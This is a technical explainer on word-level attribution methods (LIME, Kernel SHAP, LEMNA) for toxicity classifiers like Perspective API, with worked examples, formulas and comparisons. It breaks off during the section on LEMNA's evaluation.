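# Explaining Toxicity Classifiers Word by Word: Local Surrogate Methods and Sensitivity to Edited Words

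## What does it mean to explain a toxicity classifier's decision?

A toxicity classifier is a machine learning model that gives a text, usually an online comment, a score between 0 and 1 for how toxic it is. News sites and forums use these scores to warn commenters, sort comments for human moderators or hide comments from readers, and researchers use them to measure abuse across millions of posts. The score comes without reasons, so explanation methods try to supply them afterwards, most often by estimating how much each word contributed to the score.

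Most studies have used Perspective API, a free web service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A program sends it a comment and receives a score out of 1.0. One sample comment in Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes, such as threat, insult and identity attack. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) counted 241 papers that use or study the service and called it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. However, it closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

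### From crowd labels to a score

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have rated. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowd-workers label more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments and used them to train a classifier to detect personal attacks. The classifier did as well as three crowd-workers combined. Perspective grew out of this work, a collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation.

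In rough outline, several people read a comment and rate how toxic it is. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme in which each rater chooses "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The label is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) gives the example of six raters out of ten, which makes the label 0.6. Training then adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained their version on 38 million labelled records.

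Three datasets recur in the research on explanations:

- Civil Comments holds about 1.8 million reader comments, posted on some 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, with toxicity fractions for all of them and labels for the social groups mentioned in about 450,000.
- The Jigsaw toxic comment data, from a public competition, holds about 220,000 comments with six overlapping yes-or-no labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate.
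- HateXplain, by Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, holds 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, which three annotators each sorted into hateful, offensive or normal, and in which annotators also highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label.

All of these labels are open to dispute. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments, so a label of 0.5 may mean that readers were evenly split rather than that the comment was mildly toxic. Many studies discard this information. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for example, converts the Civil Comments fractions into yes-or-no labels by majority. The Civil Comments annotators also rated each comment without seeing the one it replied to, according to TensorFlow's page for the dataset.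 For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two reviewers checked the 597 HateXplain test posts (of 1,922) on which a new model disagreed with the dataset's labels, and judged 335 of those labels doubtful. They checked only disagreements, so this doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset, but the number is large enough to matter to anyone who treats the labels as the truth.

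The score that a trained classifier gives to a new comment is one step further from the raters' judgments. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. They write that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic, and that the resulting scores correspond neither to severity nor to agreement among annotators. Their objection is persuasive because only 8% of Civil Comments count as toxic. An explanation that a word adds 0.3 to a score therefore does not show that 30 more readers in a hundred would object to the comment.

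### What a threshold does

A site decides whether to publish or withhold a comment by choosing a threshold for its toxicity score. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for the commenting software Talk, gives a default of 0.8. If a comment scores higher, Talk warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still exceeds 0.8, Talk holds it back and sends it to a moderator, who sees the score.

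The choice of threshold is largely convention. Researchers have often used 0.7, which Hartmann and colleagues call ad hoc. The same GitHub discussion concerns the open-source classifiers of the Unitary team, whose Detoxify is the most used open alternative to Perspective. A reply there suggests starting at 0.7 and adds that the right value depends on how many false positives and false negatives the user can tolerate. Borkan and colleagues warn that the choice can drastically change how biased a classifier appears.

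Explaining why a comment scored 0.76 is different from explaining why it scored above the 0.7 threshold. A word that contributes 0.1 accounts for little of the score, but without it the comment would fall below the threshold. If the comment had scored 0.95, removing the same word would not change the decision.

### Local explanations, attributions and surrogate models

*Offensive Language Detection Explained* (Risch, Ruff and Krestel) distinguishes making a single decision understandable from making the whole decision function understandable. A local explanation aims at the first. It explains one prediction on one text and may not hold for another comment, even one with the same words.

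Most local explanations of text are attributions, which give each word a number. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) defines the explanation of a text with d tokens (words or pieces of words) as a list of d numbers z₁, …, z_d, where zᵢ is the contribution of the i-th token to the prediction. With many methods, the number can be negative. When Risch and colleagues explained the comment "Nobody got killed. Please tell me why you are an ignorant fool?", two of their methods gave "Please" a negative value because it counted against toxicity.

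One way to obtain attributions is to fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier on texts similar to the comment being explained. The method makes many altered copies of the comment, for instance by deleting words at random, collects the classifier's score for each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the words to those scores. The weights are the attributions. LIME, Kernel SHAP and LEMNA all follow this general plan.

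Dividing a score among words assumes that words are the right parts, and they may not be. Risch and colleagues give the example "she looks like a horse", an insult that contains no offensive word. Only one of their four classifiers recognised it as toxic, and they conclude that attributions can hardly explain such a case. Words are also not always the units a model computes with. The Perspective model of Lees and colleagues takes in raw bytes and forms its own groupings of them, so a word-level explanation of its scores divides the text differently from the model.

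### Black-box and white-box methods

Explanation methods differ in how much access to the classifier they need. A black-box method only submits texts to the classifier and records the scores. The simplest is occlusion, which removes or masks one word at a time and takes the fall in the score as that word's attribution. Surrogate methods such as LIME are also black-box methods.

White-box methods need the inside of the model, its gradients or its activations. A plain gradient method computes how fast the score would change if the numerical representation of a word shifted by a tiny amount. Integrated gradients adds up such gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′, for example an empty text, to the actual text x:

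IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the classifier's score, xᵢ is one coordinate of the text's numerical representation, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the text x. Unlike plain gradients, the attributions always sum over all coordinates to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the text's score and the baseline's.

Other white-box methods trace the score back through the network's layers or use attention weights, the numbers some networks assign to their input words to set how much each one counts. Attention weights sum to one for every comment, and Risch and colleagues found that in harmless comments the weight often fell on punctuation.

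Jigsaw has not released the Perspective model, so people outside the company can explain its decisions only with black-box methods. These methods assume that every query in one explanation reaches the same model, which the service does not guarantee. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers that users could pin. Attributions from one month may therefore fail to describe the next month's classifier.

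### Deleting a word and replacing a word

What a word "contributed" to a score is ambiguous until one says what would have stood in its place. Two definitions matter here. The deletion effect of a word is

D = f(text) − f(text without the word)

and the substitution effect is

S = f(text) − f(text with the word replaced).

In both cases a positive value means the edit lowered the score. For example, a classifier might give the comment "My tall neighbour is a clown" a score of 0.76, just above a threshold of 0.7. All the scores below are invented.

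| Edit | New score | Effect | Above 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete "clown" | 0.18 | D = 0.58 | no |
| replace "clown" with "fool" | 0.79 | S = −0.03 | yes |
| delete "tall" | 0.75 | D = 0.01 | yes |
| replace "tall" with "lovely" | 0.58 | S = 0.18 | no |
| replace "tall" with "gay" | 0.91 | S = −0.15 | yes |

Deleting "clown" changes the score a lot, but swapping it for another insult barely changes it. Deleting "tall" has almost no effect, so an explanation based on deletions would rank the word as irrelevant. Yet replacing "tall" with one word brings the comment under the threshold, and replacing it with another raises the score substantially.

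The difference arises because a word in a given comment has only one deletion effect but a separate substitution effect for each word or spelling that could replace it. Deletion can also leave a fragment such as "My tall neighbour is a", which resembles few of the classifier's training comments, so part of the measured effect may come from the broken grammar.

Such substitution effects occur in practice. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, compared with 3% when "a French man" replaced "a Black woman". Because the swap changes two words at once, it does not show how much of the 29-point gap is due to race or nationality and how much to gender.

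Some methods use the two quantities in sequence. Bhan and colleagues rewrite toxic comments by computing attributions to choose which words to change, then replacing those words until the classifier's decision flips. This procedure assumes that replacing words with high attributions will affect the decision. In the example above, it would rightly start with "clown" but would have to try something other than "fool", and it would have no reason to try "tall".

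### Who uses explanations, and for what

A developer wants to find the classifier's faults. If the same harmless word keeps getting high attributions across a batch of wrongly flagged comments, the developer can look for that word in the training data. The attributions must therefore describe the model correctly, even if they look odd.

Auditors, such as journalists or researchers outside the company, mostly test whether a classifier treats groups differently, and they can usually only query it. Replacing one group's name with another's tests this more directly than attributions do, but neither method shows where a disparity came from. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure Perspective's biases but cannot explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or how they labelled.

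Moderators have to justify removals, and Risch and colleagues quote the sort of note they leave: "Removed. Please refrain from insults." Highlighted words can speed up that work if they make sense to the moderator. A user who appeals a removal wants to know which passage caused it and often what wording would have passed, which is a question about substituting words. Risch and colleagues also write that European data protection law entitles people, under certain circumstances, to an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them.

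These users need different qualities in an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the classifier computed, and plausible if it matches the words people would mark as the reason.

The comment about the ignorant fool shows how much the two can differ. For two of the simpler classifiers that Risch and colleagues tested, the explanations highlighted "killed" as well as "fool". No moderator would call "Nobody got killed" abusive. But those classifiers reduced every word to its stem before scoring it, so "killed" became "kill", and the highlight may well describe a crude model accurately. A developer would learn something from it, but a moderator would probably stop trusting the tool.

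Plausibility is a loose standard, because people do not fully agree on which words to mark. For *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), 40 students highlighted personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.53 on whether a comment contained an attack and 0.41 on which words formed the attack. Some of the disagreement came from trivial choices, such as whether to include an article or an adverb.

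## How does a surrogate model find the words behind a toxicity score?

LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a weighted sum of words to the classifier's scores for altered copies of a comment. They differ mainly in how much each copy counts, which affects the size of a word's attribution and, for minor words, sometimes its sign. LEMNA, a method built for security software, changes the fitted model instead. Surrogate methods take no account of the words that people would highlight.

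### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for text, images and tables of data. They wanted explanations short enough for a non-expert to read. A short list of words cannot describe a complex classifier everywhere, so they required it to be accurate only in the neighbourhood of one prediction. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure for text. For a comment with d distinct words, it runs as follows:

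1. Draw a number s between 1 and d, with every value equally likely.
2. Pick s of the distinct words at random and delete them. If the comment contains "you" three times and the draw picks "you", all three go.
3. Send the shortened copy to the classifier and record its score.
4. Give the copy a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher the fewer words the copy has lost.
5. Repeat these steps until there are n copies, by default 5,000.
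6. Fit a weighted ridge regression that predicts the scores from the words each copy still contains.
7. Report the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

The regression chooses an intercept β₀ and one coefficient βⱼ for each word so as to minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ · (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the classifier's score for copy i, πᵢ is the copy's weight, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if the copy still contains word j and 0 otherwise. The first term is the surrogate's squared error, and the second is the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. By default λ is 1, and with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words the penalty is so small compared with the error that Mardaoui and Garreau leave it out of their analysis. The coefficient βⱼ is the attribution of word j. If "idiot" has a coefficient of 0.4, the surrogate's score is 0.4 higher for a copy with the word than for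 the same copy without it.

According to its documentation, the LIME code by default splits text at every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore, so a disguised "id!ot" enters the regression as two words, "id" and "ot". An alternative setting treats each occurrence of a word separately and replaces it with the string UNKWORDZ instead of deleting it. This setting is meant for classifiers that use word order, as neural classifiers generally do, but a classifier may score UNKWORDZ in unexpected ways. The code also reports at most ten words unless the user asks for more, so a word missing from the list may still have a nonzero coefficient.

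Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that the words behind each prediction could be read directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limited each prediction to at most ten words, and counted how many of those words LIME recovered. With 15,000 copies per explanation, three times the present default, LIME recovered over 90% on average for both kinds of classifier. Another procedure, which removed one influential word at a time, did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. The result is encouraging, but a neural toxicity classifier is a harder case, and there is no known list of the words it used to compare with LIME's explanation.

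### How LIME measures closeness

To compute the weights, LIME writes the original comment as a row of d ones and each copy as the same row with zeros for the deleted words. It then takes the cosine distance between the two rows, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For a copy that has lost s words the cosine is √(1 − s/d), and the weight is

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

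The bandwidth ν sets how quickly the weight falls as a copy loses words. The code multiplies the distance by 100, so its default bandwidth of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25 in the formula. In a comment with 20 distinct words, a copy missing one word gets a weight of 0.995, a copy missing ten gets 0.50, and a copy with only one word left gets 0.008.

The formula depends only on how many words were removed, so a copy without "the" is as close to the original as a copy without "idiot", although the second may mean something quite different.

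The neighbourhood is also larger than the word "local" suggests. LIME is equally likely to delete any number of words, so the average copy of a 20-word comment has lost 10.5 of them, and copies that lack a quarter of the words still carry a weight of 0.87. LIME's coefficient is therefore a word's average effect over many shortened versions of the comment, most of which nobody would write. It can differ from the effect of deleting that word from the full comment.

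### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's choice of weights was heuristic. They took theirs from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. Here the words are the players and the score is the winnings. Suppose one starts from an empty text and adds the words in a random order, each in its original position, noting how much the score changes when each word enters. The Shapley value of a word is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula,

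φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of words, S runs over every set of words that leaves out word j, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the score of the text that contains only the words in S.

Shapley values add up to f(full text) − f(empty text), as integrated gradients do. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. A second property, consistency, requires that a word's attribution not fall when the classifier is changed to respond at least as strongly to that word in every context. They proved that, among attributions that are weighted sums of present and absent words, only Shapley values have both properties and assign zero to absent words.

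The formula looks nothing like a regression, but Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression produces the same numbers. Kernel SHAP uses LIME's loss without the ridge penalty and gives a copy that keeps k of the M words the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. For the full text and the empty text the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match both scores exactly. The weights are also symmetric. With 20 words, a copy with one word left counts as much as a copy with one word missing, whereas LIME all but ignores the first.

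*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes Kernel SHAP as one case of a general scheme in which the user picks a class of simple models, a way of altering the input and a measure of error. In this scheme, drawing one kind of altered copy more often affects the fit in the same way as giving it more weight. Comparing LIME with Kernel SHAP therefore requires multiplying LIME's weight for each copy by the chance of drawing that copy.

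The case for Kernel SHAP is strong if one accepts the two properties, and the user does not have to choose a bandwidth. But the user still has to decide what the score of a text with missing words means. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average score over the values that the missing inputs might have taken, which for text would mean averaging over other words. Deleting the words is simpler but gives different Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee also report that when people divided credit in small invented problems, their answers agreed more with Shapley values than with LIME. This is evidence that Shapley values are plausible, since the participants judged what seemed fair in problems they fully understood.

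### A three-word example

Suppose a classifier scores the comment "you absolute idiot" and all its shortened copies. The empty text gets 0.05. The word "idiot" adds 0.80 wherever it appears, "you" adds another 0.10 but only together with "idiot", and "absolute" adds nothing. The eight possible texts then have these invented scores:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| you | 0.05 |
| absolute | 0.05 |
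| you absolute | 0.05 |
| idiot | 0.85 |
| absolute idiot | 0.85 |
| you idiot | 0.95 |
| you absolute idiot | 0.95 |

In half of the orders, "idiot" enters before "you" and raises the score by 0.80. In the other half, it enters after "you" and raises the score by 0.90, because the two words together add an extra 0.10. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.85. The word "you" raises the score by 0.10 when it enters after "idiot" and by nothing when it enters before, so its value is 0.05. The value of "absolute" is 0. The three values sum to 0.90, the difference between 0.95 and 0.05.

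By contrast, removing "idiot" from the full comment lowers the score by 0.90, and removing "you" lowers it by 0.10. These deletion effects sum to 1.00 because they include the extra 0.10 twice, once for each word it depends on.

An ordinary regression that gives all eight texts equal weight also produces 0.85, 0.05 and 0. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that such a regression always yields Banzhaf values, an alternative to Shapley values that takes an equally weighted average of a word's effect over all sets of other words. Banzhaf and Shapley values coincide when the classifier's score involves no interactions among three or more words, as here. However, the regression does not match the classifier at the two end points. It predicts 0.925 for the full comment, which the classifier scores at 0.95.

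LIME departs from the equal-weight regression in both its sampling and its weights:

| Words kept | Number of such texts | LIME: chance of drawing each | LIME: weight | Kernel SHAP: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (added once) | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 3 | 1/9 | 0.76 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/9 | 0.24 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.0003 | infinite |

Each random copy of the comment loses at least one word, so the full comment appears only once among the 5,000 texts, because the code places it first. About a third of the copies have no words left, but their weight is so small that they barely affect the fit. The fit depends mostly on the copies that keep two words. With these numbers, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives coefficients of about 0.86 for "idiot", 0.06 for "you" and −0.02 for "absolute".

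| Word | Deletion effect | Kernel SHAP | Equal-weight regression | LIME, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| you | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| absolute | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

The negative value for "absolute" is an artefact. Every random copy that still contains "absolute" is missing at least one of the other two words, so the extra 0.10 never appears alongside it. The regression therefore gives "absolute" a negative coefficient, although the word has no effect on the classifier's score. A moderator can safely ignore a coefficient of −0.02, but an auditor who collects small negative coefficients from thousands of short comments could mistake the pattern for a property of the classifier.

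None of the surrogates captures that "you" affects the score only when "idiot" is also present. Kernel SHAP's surrogate predicts 0.10 for "you" on its own, but the classifier gives it 0.05. The usual check of fit would not reveal the problem, because the equal-weight regression accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the eight scores.

### Insults that need several words

The methods agree closely here because almost all the toxicity lies in one word. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early version of the SHAP work, reported that LIME's weights and the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects among the inputs quite differently. In a toxicity classifier, these effects include phrases that are insulting only as a whole.

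Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas make it possible to calculate how differently LIME, Shapley values and the equal-weight regression credit the same words. Suppose a long comment contains p words that raise the score only when all of them are present, and the bandwidth is large. LIME then gives each of the p words about 6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)) of the joint effect. Each word's Shapley value is 1/p of the effect, and the equal-weight regression gives each word 1/2^(p−1).

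| Words needed together | LIME, each word | Shapley, each word | Equal-weight regression, each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

If a classifier recognised "she looks like a horse" only when all five words were present, LIME would account for about 71% of the phrase's effect and the equal-weight regression for about 31%. Shapley values would account for all of it by construction, but would still divide it evenly among five harmless words.

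Very short comments are worse for LIME. Suppose a classifier gave a three-word comment a score of 0.95, but 0.05 if any word was missing. Every random copy would then score 0.05, and only the one unaltered original would score high. LIME would give each word a coefficient of about 0.004, compared with a Shapley value of 0.30 and a deletion effect of 0.90. The LIME code also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original comment, which here would be near 0.05. A user who compares this with the classifier's score will see that the explanation has failed.

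### What theory guarantees about LIME

LIME originally had no proof that it works, even on simple classifiers, and Mardaoui and Garreau set out to provide one. They analyze the default version for text, except for the step that limits how many words appear in the explanation.

They first proved that the coefficients settle down. As the number of copies grows, the random coefficients come arbitrarily close to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the comment and the bandwidth. For a large bandwidth and a long comment, the fixed value for word j is roughly proportional to

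E[score | word j present] − (1/d) · Σ_{k≠j} E[score | word k present]

where E[score | word j present] is the average score of the copies that contain word j. A word receives a high coefficient if copies that contain it score higher than copies that contain some other typical word.

They also showed that LIME explanations are linear in the model. If a site averages the scores of two classifiers, the explanation of the average is the average of the two explanations, apart from sampling noise. This helps with random forests and other classifiers that add up many smaller ones. Linearity applies only to scores, because a decision that compares the score with a threshold is not a sum of smaller decisions.

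When a model is a decision tree that tests whether certain words are present, LIME gives large coefficients to those words and small ones to the rest. In Mardaoui and Garreau's example, a rule fires if a restaurant review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". A moderation rule that fires on "idiot", or on "shut" and "up" together, has the same form, so LIME should pick out those three words.

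Their most specific result concerns linear classifiers that take TF-IDF values as input. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, measures how much a word stands out in a text. It is high for a word that is frequent in the text and rare in a reference collection. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau use, a word that occurs m times in the comment and in N_w of the N texts in the collection gets the value

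m · ( log((N + 1) / (N_w + 1)) + 1 )

The comment's values are then divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, so the row of values has length 1. Suppose "you" occurs in 4,999 of the 9,999 comments in a collection, "absolute" in 999 and "idiot" in 99. The three words in "you absolute idiot" then have TF-IDF values of 0.25, 0.49 and 0.83.

A linear classifier multiplies each TF-IDF value by a learned weight and adds the results. Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME's coefficient for a word is close to

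1.36 × (the classifier's weight for the word) × (the word's TF-IDF value in the comment)

The product of the last two factors is the classifier's own contribution for the word, so LIME recovers that contribution up to a constant factor. The constant exceeds 1 because each row is divided by its length. For example, removing "absolute" from the text raises the TF-IDF value of "idiot" from 0.83 to 0.96. The derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth, but 100 runs with the default settings on a text of 29 distinct words agreed closely with it.

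These proofs assume TF-IDF input. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, reads words in order and computes each word's representation from its context, so the 1.36 rule does not apply to it. Linearity still holds, because a regression's coefficients are always a linear function of the scores it is fitted to. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived an explicit expression for the LIME coefficients of a classifier with a single layer of attention, and concluded that LIME captures more useful information than the attention weights do. Their classifier is much simpler than a full-sized transformer, which stacks many such layers with further processing between them.

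### Choosing the bandwidth and the number of copies

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they consider the default, which most users never change, unsatisfactory in many respects. In one text, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the bandwidth determined whether the word counted for or against the prediction. The documentation of eli5, another implementation of LIME, also warns that a different neighbourhood size can produce opposite explanations.

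The three-word example shows how this happens even without sampling noise. LIME gives "you" a coefficient of 0.03 at an infinite bandwidth and 0.06 at the default setting. As the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, with no ridge penalty, only the original and the copies that lack one word affect the fit, and the coefficient approaches the deletion effect, 0.10. None of these values is a mistake, because each averages the effect of "you" over a different set of texts, and the classifier responds to "you" in only some of those texts.

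An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), found a similar weakness in the version of LIME for tabular data. It proved that when LIME explains a linear model, its coefficients are proportional to the model's own slopes, as one would hope. But a poor choice of bandwidth can make an important input vanish from the explanation. The tabular version measures distance differently, so the result does not transfer directly to comments. For text, it is sensible to run LIME at several bandwidths and to draw no conclusion from a word whose coefficient changes sign.

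The number of copies is a separate matter, since more copies reduce random variation but do nothing about the bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee requires a number of copies that grows at least as fast as

d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) / ε²

where ε is the error one is willing to accept. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the requirement by about 500. At the default bandwidth the exponential factor alone is e¹⁶⁰, or roughly 10⁶⁹, so the guarantee says nothing about a run with 5,000 copies. In their experiments 5,000 copies were enough for texts of about 30 distinct words. For the equal-weight regression, Liu and colleagues proved a far milder requirement, in which the number of copies grows only slightly faster than the number of words. It does not cover LIME's weights, but it suggests that the ninth power reflects the method of proof more than the real need.

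Kernel SHAP also has to sample when comments are long, because 20 distinct words allow more than a million shortened copies. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that the sampled estimate is exact if the classifier simply adds up separate contributions from the words and the copies are varied enough to determine every coefficient. The error therefore comes from interactions between words. A common remedy is paired sampling, which pairs every copy with its complement, the text containing exactly the words that the copy lacks. Liu and colleagues found that this also made their Banzhaf estimates more accurate.

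Short comments do not require sampling. A comment with 12 distinct words has 4,096 possible copies, fewer than the 5,000 LIME requests by default, so one can score them all and compute the Shapley values or the regression without random error. Through a web service at one request per second, this would take 68 minutes, compared with 83 minutes for 5,000 separate requests.

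## What do explanation methods built for security add?

Computer security research has contributed a surrogate method, LEMNA, and a set of criteria for comparing explanation methods. LEMNA fits several weighted sums where LIME fits one, and it can give neighbouring inputs similar weights. It did far better than LIME in its inventors' tests but worse in an independent comparison, and there appears to be no published test of it on toxic comments. The criteria have held up better, and most apply to text with little change.

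### The case against LIME

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed *LEMNA* to explain neural networks that detect malware or analyse compiled programs. One wrongly highlighted byte can lead an analyst to misread a program, whereas a few wrongly highlighted pixels in a photograph do little harm. Guo, Mu and colleagues argued that LIME makes two assumptions that security classifiers often violate.

One of LIME's assumptions is that the classifier behaves linearly near the input. LIME fits a single weighted sum to all its altered copies of the input. If the classifier responds differently in different parts of that neighbourhood, one sum cannot be accurate everywhere. This objection has some merit for text, because LIME gives substantial weight to copies that have lost half their words.

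The other assumption is that features contribute independently. Many security classifiers are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry information forward, so the effect of a byte depends on the bytes around it. The same is true of words in a comment. In the earlier example "you absolute idiot", "you" raised the score only when "idiot" was also present.

### Several regressions instead of one

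LEMNA (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation) starts from altered copies of the input and their scores, as LIME does. It then fits K linear regressions to the scores together, in what statisticians call a mixture regression:

y = Σₖ πₖ · (βₖ · x + εₖ)

Here x is a copy, y is its score, βₖ is the list of coefficients of the k-th regression, or component, πₖ is that component's share of the mixture, and εₖ is random error with variance σₖ². Since nobody knows in advance which copies belong to which component, LEMNA estimates both by expectation maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between them:

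1. Guess starting values for all the shares, coefficients and variances.
2. Compute how likely each copy i is to belong to each component k:

   rᵢₖ = πₖ · N(yᵢ; βₖ · xᵢ, σₖ²) / Σₗ πₗ · N(yᵢ; βₗ · xᵢ, σₗ²)

   where N(y; m, σ²) is the height at y of a normal curve with mean m and variance σ².
3. Set πₖ to the average of rᵢₖ over all copies, set σₖ² to the component's average squared error weighted by rᵢₖ, and refit βₖ to the copies assigned to component k.
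4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.
5. Keep the component that best approximates the classifier near the original input, and report the features with the largest coefficients.

In the three-word comment, the four copies that contain "idiot" score 0.85, or 0.95 if they also contain "you". The four copies without "idiot" all score 0.05. Two components can reproduce all eight scores exactly if each has an intercept. One is 0.85 + 0.10 · (you), and the other is a constant 0.05. The coefficient of "you" in the first component is 0.10, which is its full effect when "idiot" is present. A single regression halves that effect.

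However, "idiot" occurs in every copy that the first component describes. The regression therefore cannot separate the effect of "idiot" from the intercept, so the most important word in the comment has no definite coefficient. The formula of Guo and colleagues has no intercept, so it would assign the whole 0.85 to "idiot", including the 0.05 that the classifier gives an empty text. If all these copies happened to share another word, the regression could not separate its effect from that of "idiot" either.

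The mixture is also less non-linear than its name suggests. The shares πₖ are the same for every copy, so averaging the components gives (Σₖ πₖβₖ) · x, which is another weighted sum. LEMNA's gain comes from sorting the copies into groups using their scores, but it learns no rule for assigning a component to a new copy whose score is unknown.

### Making neighbours share credit

To deal with dependent features, Guo and colleagues added a constraint known as the fused lasso. It applies to each component and limits how much the coefficients can change from one position to the next:

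Σⱼ₌₂ᴹ |βₖⱼ − βₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎| ≤ S

M is the number of features and S is a limit the user chooses. A small S pushes neighbouring features towards equal coefficients, so they enter the explanation as a group.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a negative review of a vacuum cleaner. Without the constraint, a regression might return only "not", which is a poor explanation because "not" can also occur in praise, as in "not bad". With the constraint, the explanation becomes "not worth the price". None of their experiments involved a text classifier.

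The same constraint blurs an explanation when a single word is responsible for the score. Suppose a classifier adds 0.8 to the score of "Which idiot wrote this" because of "idiot" and nothing for the other words. The correct coefficients are 0, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the absolute differences between neighbours add up to 1.6. With S = 0.4, the coefficient of "idiot" can exceed those of its two neighbours by at most 0.2 on average. The table gives the coefficients that a single regression with an intercept would produce from all 16 equally weighted shortened copies.

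| Limit S | which | idiot | wrote | this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 or more | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"Idiot" still ranks first at S = 0.4, but more than half of its effect has moved to harmless words, and "which" appears to add 0.22. If "idiot" were the first or last word of the comment, it would have only one neighbour, so its coefficient under the same limit would be 0.50.

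The fused lasso constraint also does not model dependence between features the way a recurrent network does. Two features with the same coefficient still contribute separately, so the surrogate adds the coefficient for one even when the other is missing. If a classifier flags "she looks like a horse" only when all five words are present, LIME already divides the credit evenly among them, and the fused lasso could only smooth out sampling noise.

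Grouping by position suits compiled code because adjacent bytes often form one instruction. It also suits some phrases in online comments, such as "shut up", but an insult and the word it depends on may be far apart.

### How LEMNA performed in its inventors' tests

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on two tasks. The first was to find where functions begin in compiled programs. They compiled 2,200 programs at four optimisation levels (O0 to O3) and trained a recurrent network for each level on sequences of up to 200 bytes. The second was to detect malicious PDF files from 135 features, such as the number of JavaScript markers, using a simpler network trained on about 10,000 files. LEMNA used K = 6 components, and both it and LIME used 500 altered copies per explanation.

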